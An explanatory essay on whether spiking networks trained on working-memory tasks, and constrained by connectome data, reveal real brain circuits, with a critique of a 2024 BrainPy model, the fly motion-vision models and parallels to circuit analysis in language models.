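# Connectome-constrained spiking networks trained on working-memory tasks, and whether the same comparison can show which circuits an AI model uses

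## The inference from a trained model to a real circuit

To learn how a brain performs a task, neuroscientists often train an artificial network on the same task and examine how the network does it. They can read every connection in the network, which nobody can do in a monkey or a mouse performing a task. If the network's activity resembles recordings from the animal, they can treat the network's mechanism as a hypothesis about the animal's. *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* describes one example, a network trained to attend to one kind of sensory evidence and ignore another. The network contained a previously unknown selection mechanism that was consistent with data from monkeys doing the task.

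More recent models copy more of the biology. In *A Differentiable Approach to Multi-scale Brain Modeling* (2024), Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained a network of spiking units on a working-memory task, basing its connections on a map of the cortex. Whether a likeness between such a network and a brain shows that the two work in the same way depends on an argument with several steps.

### Neurons, spikes and recurrent networks

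A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals from other neurons and sends out signals of its own. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief all-or-nothing pulse, called a spike, and its voltage drops back. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron's spikes affect another neuron, and the synaptic weight is the strength of that effect. Excitatory synapses push the receiving neuron towards its threshold, and inhibitory synapses push it away. Many models make each neuron's effects on others either all excitatory or all inhibitory, a rule called Dale's principle.

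A common simplification is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, write it as a rule that updates the voltage U from one time step, n, to the next:

U[n+1] = βU[n] + I[n] − S[n]

β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the voltage that remains after the leak at each step. I is the incoming current, and S is 1 if the neuron spikes and 0 if it does not. The voltage is scaled so that the threshold is 1. Suppose β is 0.9 and the voltage starts at zero. A steady input of 0.05 per step lifts the voltage towards 0.5, where the leak cancels the input, so the neuron never spikes. An input of 0.2 would lift it towards 2, so the voltage crosses the threshold at the seventh step and the neuron spikes. The current is the sum of other neurons' recent spikes, each multiplied by the weight of the synapse it came through.

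In a recurrent network, the connections form loops. Neuron A excites neuron B, which excites A, directly or through other neurons, so the network's activity depends on its activity a moment earlier. The network can therefore retain information about an input after the input ends.

### Three ways to hold a cue

Working memory is the ability to keep information available for some seconds and use it. In a simple test, a mouse sees a light on its left or its right. The light goes out, and after a delay of a few seconds the mouse must lick a spout on the side where the light had been. Nothing around the mouse during the delay indicates the correct side, so something in its brain must differ between "left" trials and "right" trials.

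One candidate is steady firing, in which a group of neurons that responds to the left light keeps firing through the delay because its members excite one another, while inhibition suppresses the rival group. Physiologists found sustained firing in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys in the 1970s, and *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* describes steady firing as the dominant model. According to *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, errors are more likely on trials with weaker persistent firing. However, Verduzco-Flores, Bodner and colleagues (2009), in *Working Memory Cells' Behavior May Be Explained by Cross-Regional Networks*, describe cells whose firing fades during the delay and others whose firing ramps up towards the response. Both kinds appear to be more common than cells that fire at a constant rate.

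A second candidate is a sequence, in which each group of neurons fires and sets off the next. The left and right lights start different sequences, and how far the activity has progressed also marks how much time has passed. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 recurrent networks on delay tasks and found two kinds of dynamics that produce such sequences. In one, the activity passes through a region where it changes very slowly, then settles. In the other, it follows a closed loop, called a limit cycle, and would repeat the sequence if the trial went on. Both work equally well within the trial.

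The third candidate needs hardly any firing during the delay. A burst of spikes can briefly change the strength of the synapses it passes through, and the pattern of altered synapses then stores the cue. *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans* motivates this idea with recordings in which spiking during the delay was intermittent or absent. The brain would need only a signal that carries no information about the cue to read the memory out. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, such a signal arrives at the end of the delay and reactivates the stored pattern because it runs through the altered synapses.

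These candidates can overlap. *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* points out that a temporary strengthening of synapses can also help sustain steady firing, so evidence for synaptic change does not by itself count against steady firing.

### Training a network that spikes

Nobody has to build any of these mechanisms in by hand. A modeller can start from random weights and let training find weights that solve the task. The usual method is gradient descent. The modeller defines a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight w leading into a neuron with voltage U and output S, the chain rule of calculus splits the calculation into three factors:

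∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂S × ∂S/∂U × ∂U/∂w

In a spiking neuron, the middle factor is zero at almost every voltage. The output is a step function of voltage, 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. A zero factor makes the whole product zero. For example, if a neuron has a voltage of 0.7 and a threshold of 1, a slightly larger weight might raise the voltage to 0.71, but the neuron would still not fire and the loss would not change. A much larger weight would make the neuron fire and might correct the answer, but the gradient does not reflect this because it measures only the effect of very small changes.

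A surrogate gradient is a smooth function, peaking at the threshold, that stands in for the missing derivative ∂S/∂U. The network still runs forward with real spikes, and the training procedure uses the surrogate only when it works back from the error to the weights. One common choice is 1/(1 + k|U − ϑ|)², where ϑ is the threshold and k sets how sharp the peak is. With k at 10, the neuron at 0.7 gets a value of about 0.06, and a neuron at 0.95, which nearly fired, gets about 0.44. Both can now take part in the correction, the second more strongly. Researchers have used many different shapes for this function, and Neftci and colleagues conclude from the variety that success does not depend crucially on the details. The tutorial *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the surrogate lets errors travel back past silent neurons, but a weight changes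 only where there is spiking activity.

Surrogate gradients were used in practice before their theory was worked out. Neftci and colleagues described the surrogate as the slope of a smoother, "virtual" loss. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) reports that this description does not hold in general, and finds a sounder basis in networks whose neurons fire at random, with a probability that depends on their voltage. In these networks, the surrogate matches the derivative of the function that relates voltage to firing probability.

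Kim, Li and Sejnowski (2019), in *Simple Framework for Constructing Functional Spiking Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by training a network whose units had smooth firing rates instead of spikes, then copying its weights into a spiking network with the same layout. Before copying the weights, they had to scale down the recurrent and output ones. In their 200-unit example, the right scaling factor was 0.02, and a copy with unscaled weights could not do the task.

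Training is a tool for finding the network's weights. The standard procedure sends errors backwards through a stored record of the network's past activity, which a brain could not do without further approximations. The comparison with the brain therefore applies to the trained network, not to how it was trained.

### The four premises

Wang and colleagues reported that their trained network replicated the neural activity and the distribution of synaptic weights seen in biology. The full argument from such a match to a claim about the brain is as follows.

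1. The model shares the brain's constraints.
2. The model has learned the brain's task.
3. The model's activity and synaptic weights resemble the brain's.
4. Networks that are alike in these respects use the same circuit.

Therefore the brain uses the model's circuit.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion. The constraints in premise 1 can include spikes, separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and a connectome (a map of neural connections). Some connectomes show single neurons and others only cell types or whole brain areas, so a model can share this constraint with the real circuit in more or less detail.

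In premise 2, "task" has to include small procedural details. When Kurtkaya and colleagues added a 30-millisecond post-response period to one of their tasks, networks mostly learned limit cycles, whereas before the change they had tended to settle into stable points. Premise 3 contains two comparisons, one between the model's activity and recorded activity on some stated measure, and the other between two histograms of synaptic strength. The histograms don't show which neurons the synapses connect.

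Premise 4 is a general claim about networks, so measurements on one model and one brain cannot establish it. The best-developed case for it rests on what Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins called contravariance in 2024, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions will be more alike. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned this idea into theorems about layered networks. If two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with no unnecessary parts, and in two neighbouring layers the activity of one network is a linear transformation of the other's, then the individual units that the task uses must match as well. Yamins and Nayebi say a theory is needed because similarities between models and brains are correlations, and it is not obvious how strongly these support the conclusion that both arrived at the same solution.

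### The same question about an AI model

People design the procedure that trains an AI model, but they do not specify what the model learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Interpretability researchers ask a version of the neuroscientists' question when they ask which parts of a trained model it relies on for a given capability. They have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every weight in the model and overwrite any part of its activity.

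*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The group therefore affects the answer, but the demonstration doesn't show whether four of its neurons, or four quite different ones, would have been enough. Four terms help distinguish these questions.

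A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed to carry out a given behaviour. In the mouse, the neurons that keep one another firing after a left light, and the inhibitory neurons that suppress competing neurons, would be a circuit for remembering "left". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit loosely, as any part of the network that contains a path from input to output, and then tests separately how well that part reproduces the behaviour. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes in its definition the requirement that the part be sufficient to produce the behaviour. In a language model, a circuit's components are typically attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLPs, which process the information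 at each position.

A network relies on a component for a capability, under a given intervention, if changing the component in that way changes the capability. A claim about reliance is therefore incomplete unless it states the intervention. For example, Yavuz found that setting the activity of 12 neurons to zero affected a small language model's performance on questions about capital cities, but replacing their activity with values from other capital-city questions had little effect.

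Degeneracy means that several different circuits produce the same behaviour or activity. The word comes from biology, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies it to trained networks as well. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, supply a very clean case. Their network receives a number and must give it back after a delay τ. With recurrent weights W, input weights b and output weights c, a linear network succeeds whenever

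cᵀ exp((W − I)τ) b = 1

where I is now the identity matrix. That is one equation. A network of 100 neurons has 10,200 weights with which to satisfy it. One solution keeps a single pattern of activity alive throughout the delay, much like steady firing. Another passes the signal down a long chain, so that it arrives at the output at the right moment, much like a sequence.

Different solutions can also lie close together. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started with a network that stored its memories as eight fixed points of activity and changed its weights in directions that barely affected the output. The fixed points disappeared and the activity drifted within eight separate regions instead, but the network still solved the task with accuracy above 0.999.

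A circuit is identifiable if the available data and constraints single it out from the other candidates. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then checked every circuit inside it. Many computed XOR perfectly on their own, so perfect performance did not identify the circuit. More evidence can rule out some candidates even when different circuits perform the same task. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* describes networks that all produced accurate muscle commands but differed internally. Only those in which training had changed the recurrent connections by an intermediate amount matched recordings from motor cortex.

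A behaviour can rely on a component even when the mechanism behind the behaviour cannot be identified. As Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position*, "Validation is not identification." An experimenter who changes a component and sees the behaviour change has measured an effect. Concluding that the component belongs to the one mechanism behind the behaviour requires further assumptions, for example that the change did not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant.

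## The 2024 network trained on a working-memory task

Wang and colleagues presented their network in a short workshop paper in July 2024. The paper is mainly about BrainPy, their group's simulation software, which can calculate gradients through a model of neural tissue. They used it to fit single model neurons to electrical data, join such neurons into a network and train the network on a task. They call the memory network an illustration of this whole procedure, and they do not conclude that the brain uses the network's circuit. However, they do make a claim in the abstract that such a conclusion would require, which is that the trained network "successfully replicates observed neural activity and synaptic weight distributions".

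### Counting cues on the left and right

The task comes from experiments on mice. In *History-dependent variability in population dynamics during evidence accumulation in cortex*, Morcos and Harvey (2016) studied the posterior parietal cortex, where visual input and movement signals converge, while mice ran through a virtual maze. According to Harvard Medical School's *Maze Runners*, the maze was T-shaped and showed up to six dots on either side. The mice earned sweetened water by turning towards the side with more dots, which took them about a month to learn.

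Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020) had already trained spiking networks on the same task in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*. They point out that the task is hard because neither the order of the cues nor the side of the last one matters, so the learner has to count the cues on each side separately and compare the totals. *BrainPy, a flexible, integrative, efficient, and extensible framework*, the 2023 paper that introduced the simulator, also includes a spiking network trained on evidence accumulation.

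In the 2024 version, 100 input neurons stand in for the mouse's senses. They form four groups of 25:

- The "left" and "right" groups fire at up to 40 spikes per second during the first 1,100 milliseconds, when the cues arrive.
- The "recall" group fires during the last 150 milliseconds, when the network must answer.
- The "noise" group fires at 10 spikes per second throughout, as a substitute for background activity from the rest of the cortex.

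The network therefore receives evidence already sorted into left and right, whereas a mouse has to extract it from a moving scene. The network also has to retain the evidence for less time. The last mark on the time axis in Wang and colleagues' plots is at 2,000 milliseconds, so the delay between the cue period and the answer is at most a second. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports a related mouse experiment in which the cues lasted about four seconds and the delay about two. A mechanism that fades after a second could therefore be sufficient for the network's task but not for the mouse's.

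### The neurons and synapses

The network has 400 recurrent neurons, 320 excitatory and 80 inhibitory. This 4:1 ratio is one of its biological constraints. Each neuron is a generalized integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds two internal currents to the leaky neuron described earlier. Its voltage V follows

τ_V dV/dt = −V + V_rest + R(I₁ + I₂ + I_ext)

τ_V sets how quickly the voltage responds, V_rest is the resting voltage, R is the membrane's resistance, and I_ext is the current arriving through synapses. I₁ is a fast internal current and I₂ is a slow one, and both decay towards zero between spikes. When the neuron spikes, V returns to V_rest, I₁ jumps to a fixed value A₁, and I₂ changes by a fixed amount A₂.

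I₁ jumps to the same value at every spike, but I₂ changes by a set amount each time, so it can build up. If A₂ is −1 and the slow current I₂ loses a tenth of its size between spikes, it is −1 after the first spike, −1.9 after the second and −2.71 after the third. This growing negative current makes each further spike harder to produce, so the neuron's firing slows under a steady input. Physiologists call this adaptation, and it is common in cortical neurons.

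Wang and colleagues fitted A₁, A₂ and the two decay times so that the model neurons would show adaptation and tonic spiking, which is continued firing under a continued input. It is not entirely clear what data they used. Their general account of the method mentions recordings made while current is injected into a neuron. But they specify a cortical pyramidal neuron only when fitting a more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, which the memory network does not use. The network's neurons have a cortical style of firing, but nothing links them to the parietal neurons of a mouse doing this task.

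The synapses are conductance-based. In a simpler model, a spike adds a fixed amount of current to the receiving neuron. Here it opens a channel, and the resulting current depends on the receiving neuron's voltage:

I_ext = g_exc(E_exc − V) + g_inh(E_inh − V)

Each excitatory spike raises the conductance g_exc by the weight of its synapse, and each inhibitory spike raises g_inh in the same way. Excitatory synapses pull the neuron's voltage towards E_exc, which is 0 millivolts, and inhibitory synapses pull it towards E_inh, which is −120. At −60 millivolts, equal conductances pull equally strongly in both directions. At −45, close to the firing threshold of −40, the factor multiplying g_exc has fallen from 60 to 45 and the factor multiplying g_inh has risen from 60 to 75, so the same inhibitory synapse has a stronger effect. These synapses keep the voltage within a realistic range without any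 extra rule, although −120 millivolts is well below the −50 to −80 that the authors give as usual for a neuron that is not firing.

These choices limit where the network can store its counts. A synaptic conductance decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, so less than 1% of it remains after 50 milliseconds, and it cannot hold the counts through the delay. The weights are fixed during a trial, so the network cannot use the third candidate from the previous section, a memory stored in briefly altered synapses, even if the brain does. The network could still store the counts in continued firing, steady or in sequence, or in the slow current I₂, which may still be large in a neuron that fired often during the cues and then stopped.

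In Bellec and colleagues' network, between 25% and 40% of the neurons had a slow variable of this kind, a firing threshold that rose after each spike. When they removed this adaptation, the network could not learn the task, even with the standard training method. Wang and colleagues report no version of their network without the slow current. Their network may hold its counts partly inside single neurons, and a diagram of its connections would then leave out part of the mechanism.

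### What "connectomic connectivity" means

Wang and colleagues say the network's wiring follows principles derived from the neocortical connectome. According to the appendix, they connected the 400 neurons at random, with a 10% probability for each possible connection. They based this figure on published cortical data, in which neighbouring neurons connect more often than that and distant neurons less often.

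The model takes only one number from the connectome, the connection probability of 0.1. The procedure yields about 16,000 connections (400 × 400 × 0.1), none of which copies a connection in a mapped brain. A typical neuron receives input from 32 excitatory and 8 inhibitory neurons, chosen at random. The model has no cortical layers and no cell types beyond these two classes. It also leaves out distance, even though the published probabilities depend on it. Running the procedure again would produce a network that shares only about a tenth of its connections with the first.

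Each input neuron connects to every recurrent neuron, so the 10% figure does not apply to these connections. There are 40,000 of them, two and a half times as many as the recurrent connections. The output is a weighted sum of the recurrent neurons' spikes, smoothed over time. The authors say they chose this form because nobody knows how the brain reads out such signals.

The paper argues for using a connectome because networks with completely different connectivity can perform the same task, so a model needs the brain's wiring if it is to link the organization of real networks to their functions. This concern, known as degeneracy, is valid. But it makes the loose wiring here more of a problem, because a 10% connection probability rules out very few of the alternative networks. There is also no obvious control for the wiring. A modeller with a detailed map can shuffle the connections and check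 whether the results get worse, but shuffling this network would only produce another random network of the same kind.

Premise 1, that the model shares the brain's constraints, therefore holds only in a limited sense. The network has spikes, adaptation, separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and a plausible density of connections. That density provides almost no information about which neurons form the circuit.

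### Training with errors that arrive late

Wang and colleagues trained the network to minimize the cross-entropy between its output and the correct answer during the recall period. For a choice between two sides, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct side. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. It does not include recorded activity or measured synapses, so training did not directly reward resemblance to a brain. This is a large part of what would make any resemblance interesting.

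For the surrogate gradient, they first rescaled the voltage so that −60 millivolts becomes 0 and the threshold becomes 1, then used

surrogate = max(0, 0.3 × (1 − |V − 1|))

This is a triangle that peaks at the threshold. A neuron at 0.7 gets a value of 0.21, and one at or below 0 gets 0. Bellec and colleagues had used the same triangle and factor of 0.3.

Timing is the greater difficulty. The loss covers only the last 150 milliseconds of a trial, but the weights that determine how the network registers a cue act a second or more earlier. The standard training method, backpropagation through time, stores a record of activity that grows with the length of the trial. When Wang and colleagues tested this method on a dataset of hand gestures, they ran out of computer memory on sequences longer than 600 steps. A trial of the working-memory task has about 2,000 steps of one millisecond each.

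They instead used an online rule from a package called BrainScale, whose current documentation calls it BrainTrace. An online rule works forwards. Each synapse carries an eligibility trace, a running record of how its weight has affected the neuron it leads into. When an error arrives, the rule combines it with the trace. Bellec and colleagues proved that the gradient can take this form exactly:

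dL/dw = Σ_t (learning signal at time t) × (eligibility trace at time t)

The exact learning signal includes a spike's effect on all later spikes in the network, which is unknown when the spike occurs. The rule therefore approximates the signal by counting only the spike's direct effect on the output. It still works on this task because the traces of adapting neurons last as long as their adaptation, so a trace that starts with a cue in the first second is still there when the error arrives.

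In the gesture test, the online rule used less than half a gigabyte of memory, ran about twice as fast as backpropagation through time and reached comparable accuracy. Wang and colleagues report accuracy figures for a trained network only in this test. For the memory task, they write that they trained the network to count the cues and produce the correct response, but they don't report how often it succeeded.

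The missing figure matters for premise 2, that the model has learned the brain's task, because a network can do fairly well on this task without counting. If each trial has five cues, each equally likely to be on the left or the right, a network that remembers only the last cue and answers with its side will be right on 69% of trials. A score near 100% would rule out this shortcut, as would a breakdown of the errors by cue order. Bellec and colleagues published learning curves, averaged over 20 runs, including one for a sparsely connected network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons that learned the task. A network of this general type can therefore learn it, and the 2024 network may well have done so.

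### The claim about neural activity

The evidence that the network replicates observed activity is a set of plots of its own spikes and voltages, with a short description. During the cue period, inhibitory neurons responded strongly after each stimulus, while excitatory neurons fired at lower rates. During recall, inhibitory neurons rarely spiked. Wang and colleagues do not compare these plots with animal recordings, cite an experiment that found the same pattern, or calculate a measure of agreement. Their description also omits the delay, when the network has to remember.

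Suitable recordings from the mice had been public since 2021, in *Dataset of 'History-dependent variability in population dynamics during evidence accumulation in cortex'*. The dataset contains the animals' behaviour and the activity of neurons in their parietal cortex, recorded by calcium imaging, which tracks activity through changes in fluorescence.

Morcos and Harvey had also found specific neural dynamics for a model to reproduce. In the mice, activity moved rapidly from one set of neurons to another. Each cue changed the probabilities that one pattern of activity would follow another, and the change lasted for some seconds. A series of cues produced a chain of these changes that together represented the accumulated evidence. The same total could correspond to several distinguishable patterns because earlier events in the trial, and even in previous trials, still influenced the activity.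 They concluded that accumulating evidence does not require two groups of neurons that compete until one wins.

This suggests a test using two trials, each with three cues on the left and one on the right. The right-hand cue comes first in one trial and last in the other, but the correct answer is the same. A network that keeps only a running difference between the sides would reach the same state in both trials, whereas activity in the mouse's cortex also depended on the order of events. Both mechanisms solve the task, and a comparison with the public recordings might have shown which one the trained network resembled. Without such a comparison, no evidence from neural activity supports premise 3.

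### The claim about synaptic weights

Wang and colleagues plot histograms of the weights before and after training and write that the trained weights are distributed much as in biological measurements. Excitatory weights follow the tail of a Gaussian, or bell curve, and inhibitory weights follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. A log-normal histogram rises from zero to a peak and then falls slowly, with a few very strong synapses far to the right.

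The starting weights are essential for judging this. The authors drew every recurrent weight from a Gaussian centred on zero and removed the minus sign from the negative ones:

w = |√(s/n) × z|

Here z is a random draw from a standard bell curve, n is the number of neurons that send input, and s is 1 for excitatory and 4 for inhibitory synapses. Before training, both histograms are therefore the right-hand half of a bell curve. An untrained network would already show the shape of excitatory weights that the authors present as a likeness to biology.

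Training did change the excitatory weights, judging by the plot axes. The density scale goes up to 7 before training and 60 afterwards, while the weights still extend to about 0.4. Half a bell curve with a peak density of 60 would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, so a weight of 0.4 would be 30 standard deviations out, which is practically impossible. Most of the weights must have collected in a narrow band, probably near zero, with a long tail of stronger ones. This result is more interesting than "the tail of a Gaussian", but the paper does not analyse it or give the proportion of weights near zero or a fitted curve for the rest.

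The inhibitory weights are the better evidence because they did not start out log-normal, but there is a problem with the measurement they are compared to. One of the two works cited for the log-normal shape, by Loewenstein and colleagues, is about the sizes of dendritic spines, which are small protrusions on a neuron's branches. The synapses on spines are mostly excitatory, and spine size is a common stand-in for their strength. The citation therefore supports a log-normal distribution for excitatory synapses, the class the paper describes as having a Gaussian tail. Read this way, the comparison counts against the model, or at best compares inhibitory synapses in the model with excitatory synapses in the brain.

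The paper also reports no statistical test. The network has only about 3,200 inhibitory connections, and other skewed distributions can look much like a log-normal in a histogram. A simple first step would have been to plot the logarithms of the weights and check whether they form a symmetrical bell curve. The paper doesn't report a control either, such as the same network trained with the correct answers assigned at random. If that network's inhibitory weights also became log-normal, the shape would come from the learning rule and have nothing to do with memory.

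### The authors' own list of limits

Wang and colleagues discuss several of the method's weaknesses in an appendix. Recordings and connectomes are incomplete, and detailed maps cover only small volumes of tissue. The model treats each neuron as a single point without branches. It also leaves out neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how whole populations of neurons behave) and changes in synapses during a task. Wang and colleagues cannot say whether the method would work for a network the size of a brain.

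They point out that adding biological detail usually makes a network train less well. This affects the inference to a real circuit, because a modeller who adds detail to strengthen premise 1 may end up with a network that is worse at the task, which weakens premise 2.

The other concerns interpretability. The authors warn that gradient-based training can produce a model that fits the data without yielding a mechanism anyone can understand. Their own network is an example, because they don't report how it keeps the two counts through the delay, which neurons take part, or what happens when some of them are removed. A reader who accepted all four premises could conclude only that the brain uses the same circuit as this network, and nobody has yet described that circuit.

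## What a wiring diagram fixes and what it leaves open

The 2024 memory network used only one number from a connectome, the probability that two neurons connect. Far more detailed maps exist, including maps of the whole fruit fly brain that show individual synapses. A model that uses such a map satisfies premise 1, that the model shares the brain's constraints, much better than a random network with the right connection density does. But a connectome does not record how excitable each neuron is, how quickly it responds or how strongly a single synapse acts, so the modeler must supply these values before the model can run.

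### From one probability to a map of areas

A single connection probability is a crude summary even of density. According to *Structural and dynamical properties of local cortical networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Stepanyants, 2018), most reported connection probabilities in the cortex lie between 0.10 and 0.19 when the sending neuron is excitatory, and between 0.25 and 0.56 when it is inhibitory. The 2024 network used 0.1 for both, so it has less than half as many inhibitory connections as even the low end of the inhibitory range would give. A single probability also misses certain three-cell patterns that real neurons form more often than chance, and it doesn't specify which neurons connect or how strong each connection is.

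Better data would narrow the choice of parameters but not settle it. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (2017) that realistic spiking models remain underconstrained even when they include everything known about connectivity, so a modeller always has to explore a range of parameters.

An area-to-area map is the next step up in detail. To make one, anatomists inject a fluorescent tracer into one brain area and measure where the labelled fibres end. Ding, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain*, used such a map to connect 43 areas of the mouse cortex. Each model area contains two excitatory groups, one for each of two possible stimuli, and a shared inhibitory group. The model tracks the average firing of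 each group, not single spikes. After a half-second stimulus to the primary visual cortex, activity there soon died away, but many frontal areas kept firing for more than ten seconds.

The raw map did not predict which areas would stay active. The total strength of an area's incoming connections correctly predicted whether it would stay active 51% of the time. Among the areas that did, that strength had no significant correlation with firing rate (r = 0.25). Ding and colleagues attribute the failure to a gap in the tracing data, which show where fibres end but not which kind of cell they contact. Two areas that excite each other's excitatory cells can keep each other firing, but if one of them mainly contacts inhibitory cells in the other, the loop won't sustain a memory.

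They therefore adjusted each connection in two ways. The first uses the measured density of an important class of inhibitory cell in the receiving area. The second uses an assumed rule that connections running down the cortical hierarchy favour inhibitory cells. With both adjustments, the correlation rose to 0.89 and the accuracy to 95%. However, the activity being predicted is the model's own, and the model already contains the assumed rule. The result identifies what drives the model, but anatomical evidence is needed to establish whether the rule holds in a mouse.

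The cortical map also leaves several strengths free, including those of excitation and inhibition within each area and of the connections between areas, so the same map is compatible with different memory mechanisms. In the main version of the model, loops between cortical areas hold the memory. In a second version, Ding and colleagues weakened those loops and added the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Silencing the model thalamus then abolished the memory.

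### The fly's motion pathway

Maps of individual neurons leave much less open. The fullest test of what they determine comes from vision, where physiologists have recorded from a large share of the cell types. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the pathways a fly uses to detect motion. Their software is called flyvis.

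A fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, each with a column of neurons beneath it that varies little from one facet to the next. Lappalainen and colleagues combined two electron-microscope reconstructions of small parts of this system, sorted the neurons into 64 types, and counted the synapses between types at each distance across the columns. They repeated this pattern over 721 columns, which gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The resulting map specifies how many synapses a cell in one column makes on a cell in the next, but it describes an idealized fly in which every column is the same.

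The model neurons do not spike, and neither do many real neurons in this part of the brain. The voltage of neuron i follows

τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + V_rest + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + eᵢ

where f(V) is V when V is positive and 0 otherwise, and eᵢ is the input from the video, which only the light receptors get. The weight has three factors:

wᵢⱼ = α × σ × N

The map gives N, the number of synapses. The sign σ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition. It comes mostly from data on which genes each cell type expresses, though it is guessed for a few types. The remaining factor, α, is the strength of one synapse, which nobody has measured, so it has to be learned in training.

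All connections from one cell type to another share one value of α. Ten synapses from a cell of type Mi1 onto one of type T4 are therefore exactly twice as strong as five, but five synapses from Mi1 could be stronger or weaker than five from another type, Tm3. The 604 connected pairs of types give 604 values of α. Each type also has one time constant τ and one resting voltage V_rest. One very large cell type counts twice, which makes 65 of each and 734 free parameters in total.

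Lappalainen and colleagues also calculate how many parameters the network would have if less were known about it. With unrestricted connections, a network of this size would have about 2.2 billion. Treating all columns as identical reduces that to 3 million, and allowing connections only between nearby columns reduces it to 384,605. The connectome provides the last two reductions. Knowing which cell types connect brings the number to 55,185, and knowing the relative synapse counts brings it to 734. The largest reduction comes from assuming that the columns repeat, a fact about insect eyes that biologists could use without a connectome.

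The training task was to estimate how fast and in which direction each part of the image was moving in clips from the animated film *Sintel*. A second, smaller network, the decoder, turned the model's activity into these estimates. The decoder received only the current activity, so it could not detect motion by comparing frames and had to rely on the fly network for that. Training used no neural recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks, all with the same map, and compared the cells in them with results from 26 earlier studies.

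The predictions agreed well with experiments. Some visual neurons respond to increases in light and others to decreases, and the median prediction was correct for all 32 cell types for which physiologists had established the preference. The model also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the known motion detectors, are selective for direction and that their immediate inputs are not. In the best networks, T4 detects motion by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from one side, as experiments had indicated. One clear error was that the model's Tm4 cells responded to a small flash of light with the wrong sign.

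Lappalainen and colleagues tested which information mattered by withholding parts of it. With the full map but random values for the free parameters, the networks still got most light preferences right but did poorly on direction, so training on the task was necessary. Networks given only which cell types connect, with the rest learned, predicted activity poorly. Networks given which individual cells connect, but not the synapse counts, could predict which cells are selective for direction but not the direction each one prefers. At least in this circuit, a neuron-level map therefore determines much that a cell-type map does not.

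### Opposite tuning with nearly equal error

The 50 trained networks fell into three clusters with different solutions. T4 cells come in four subtypes, each preferring one direction of motion, and in real flies the subtype T4c prefers upward motion. In the first cluster, T4c also preferred upward motion, and the average task error was 5.297. In the second, it preferred downward motion, and the error was 5.316. In the third, it had no preferred direction, and the error was 5.357.

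Liu (2026) calculates in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that a network which always reports no motion has an error of 5.77. The upward cluster's error is 0.47 lower than this, and the downward cluster's is 0.45 lower. A network can therefore do the task almost equally well when one of its main motion detectors responds to the opposite direction.

The two solutions also differ in mechanism. T4c receives inhibition from two neighbouring cell types, Mi4 and Mi9. In real flies and in the upward cluster, Mi4 responds to increasing light and Mi9 to decreasing light. In the downward cluster these preferences are swapped, so the delayed inhibition arrives from the other side. The model therefore shows degeneracy (several circuits with the same behaviour) even though its connections are all fixed.

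Lappalainen and colleagues suggested that task error could help choose between solutions, because networks with lower error tended to have more realistic tuning (r = 0.60). *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (2026) tested this by retraining ensembles of these networks under nominally identical conditions. Task performance stayed similar, but the cluster with the lowest error did not reliably have the tuning of a real fly, and small changes in error could change the clusters' ranking.

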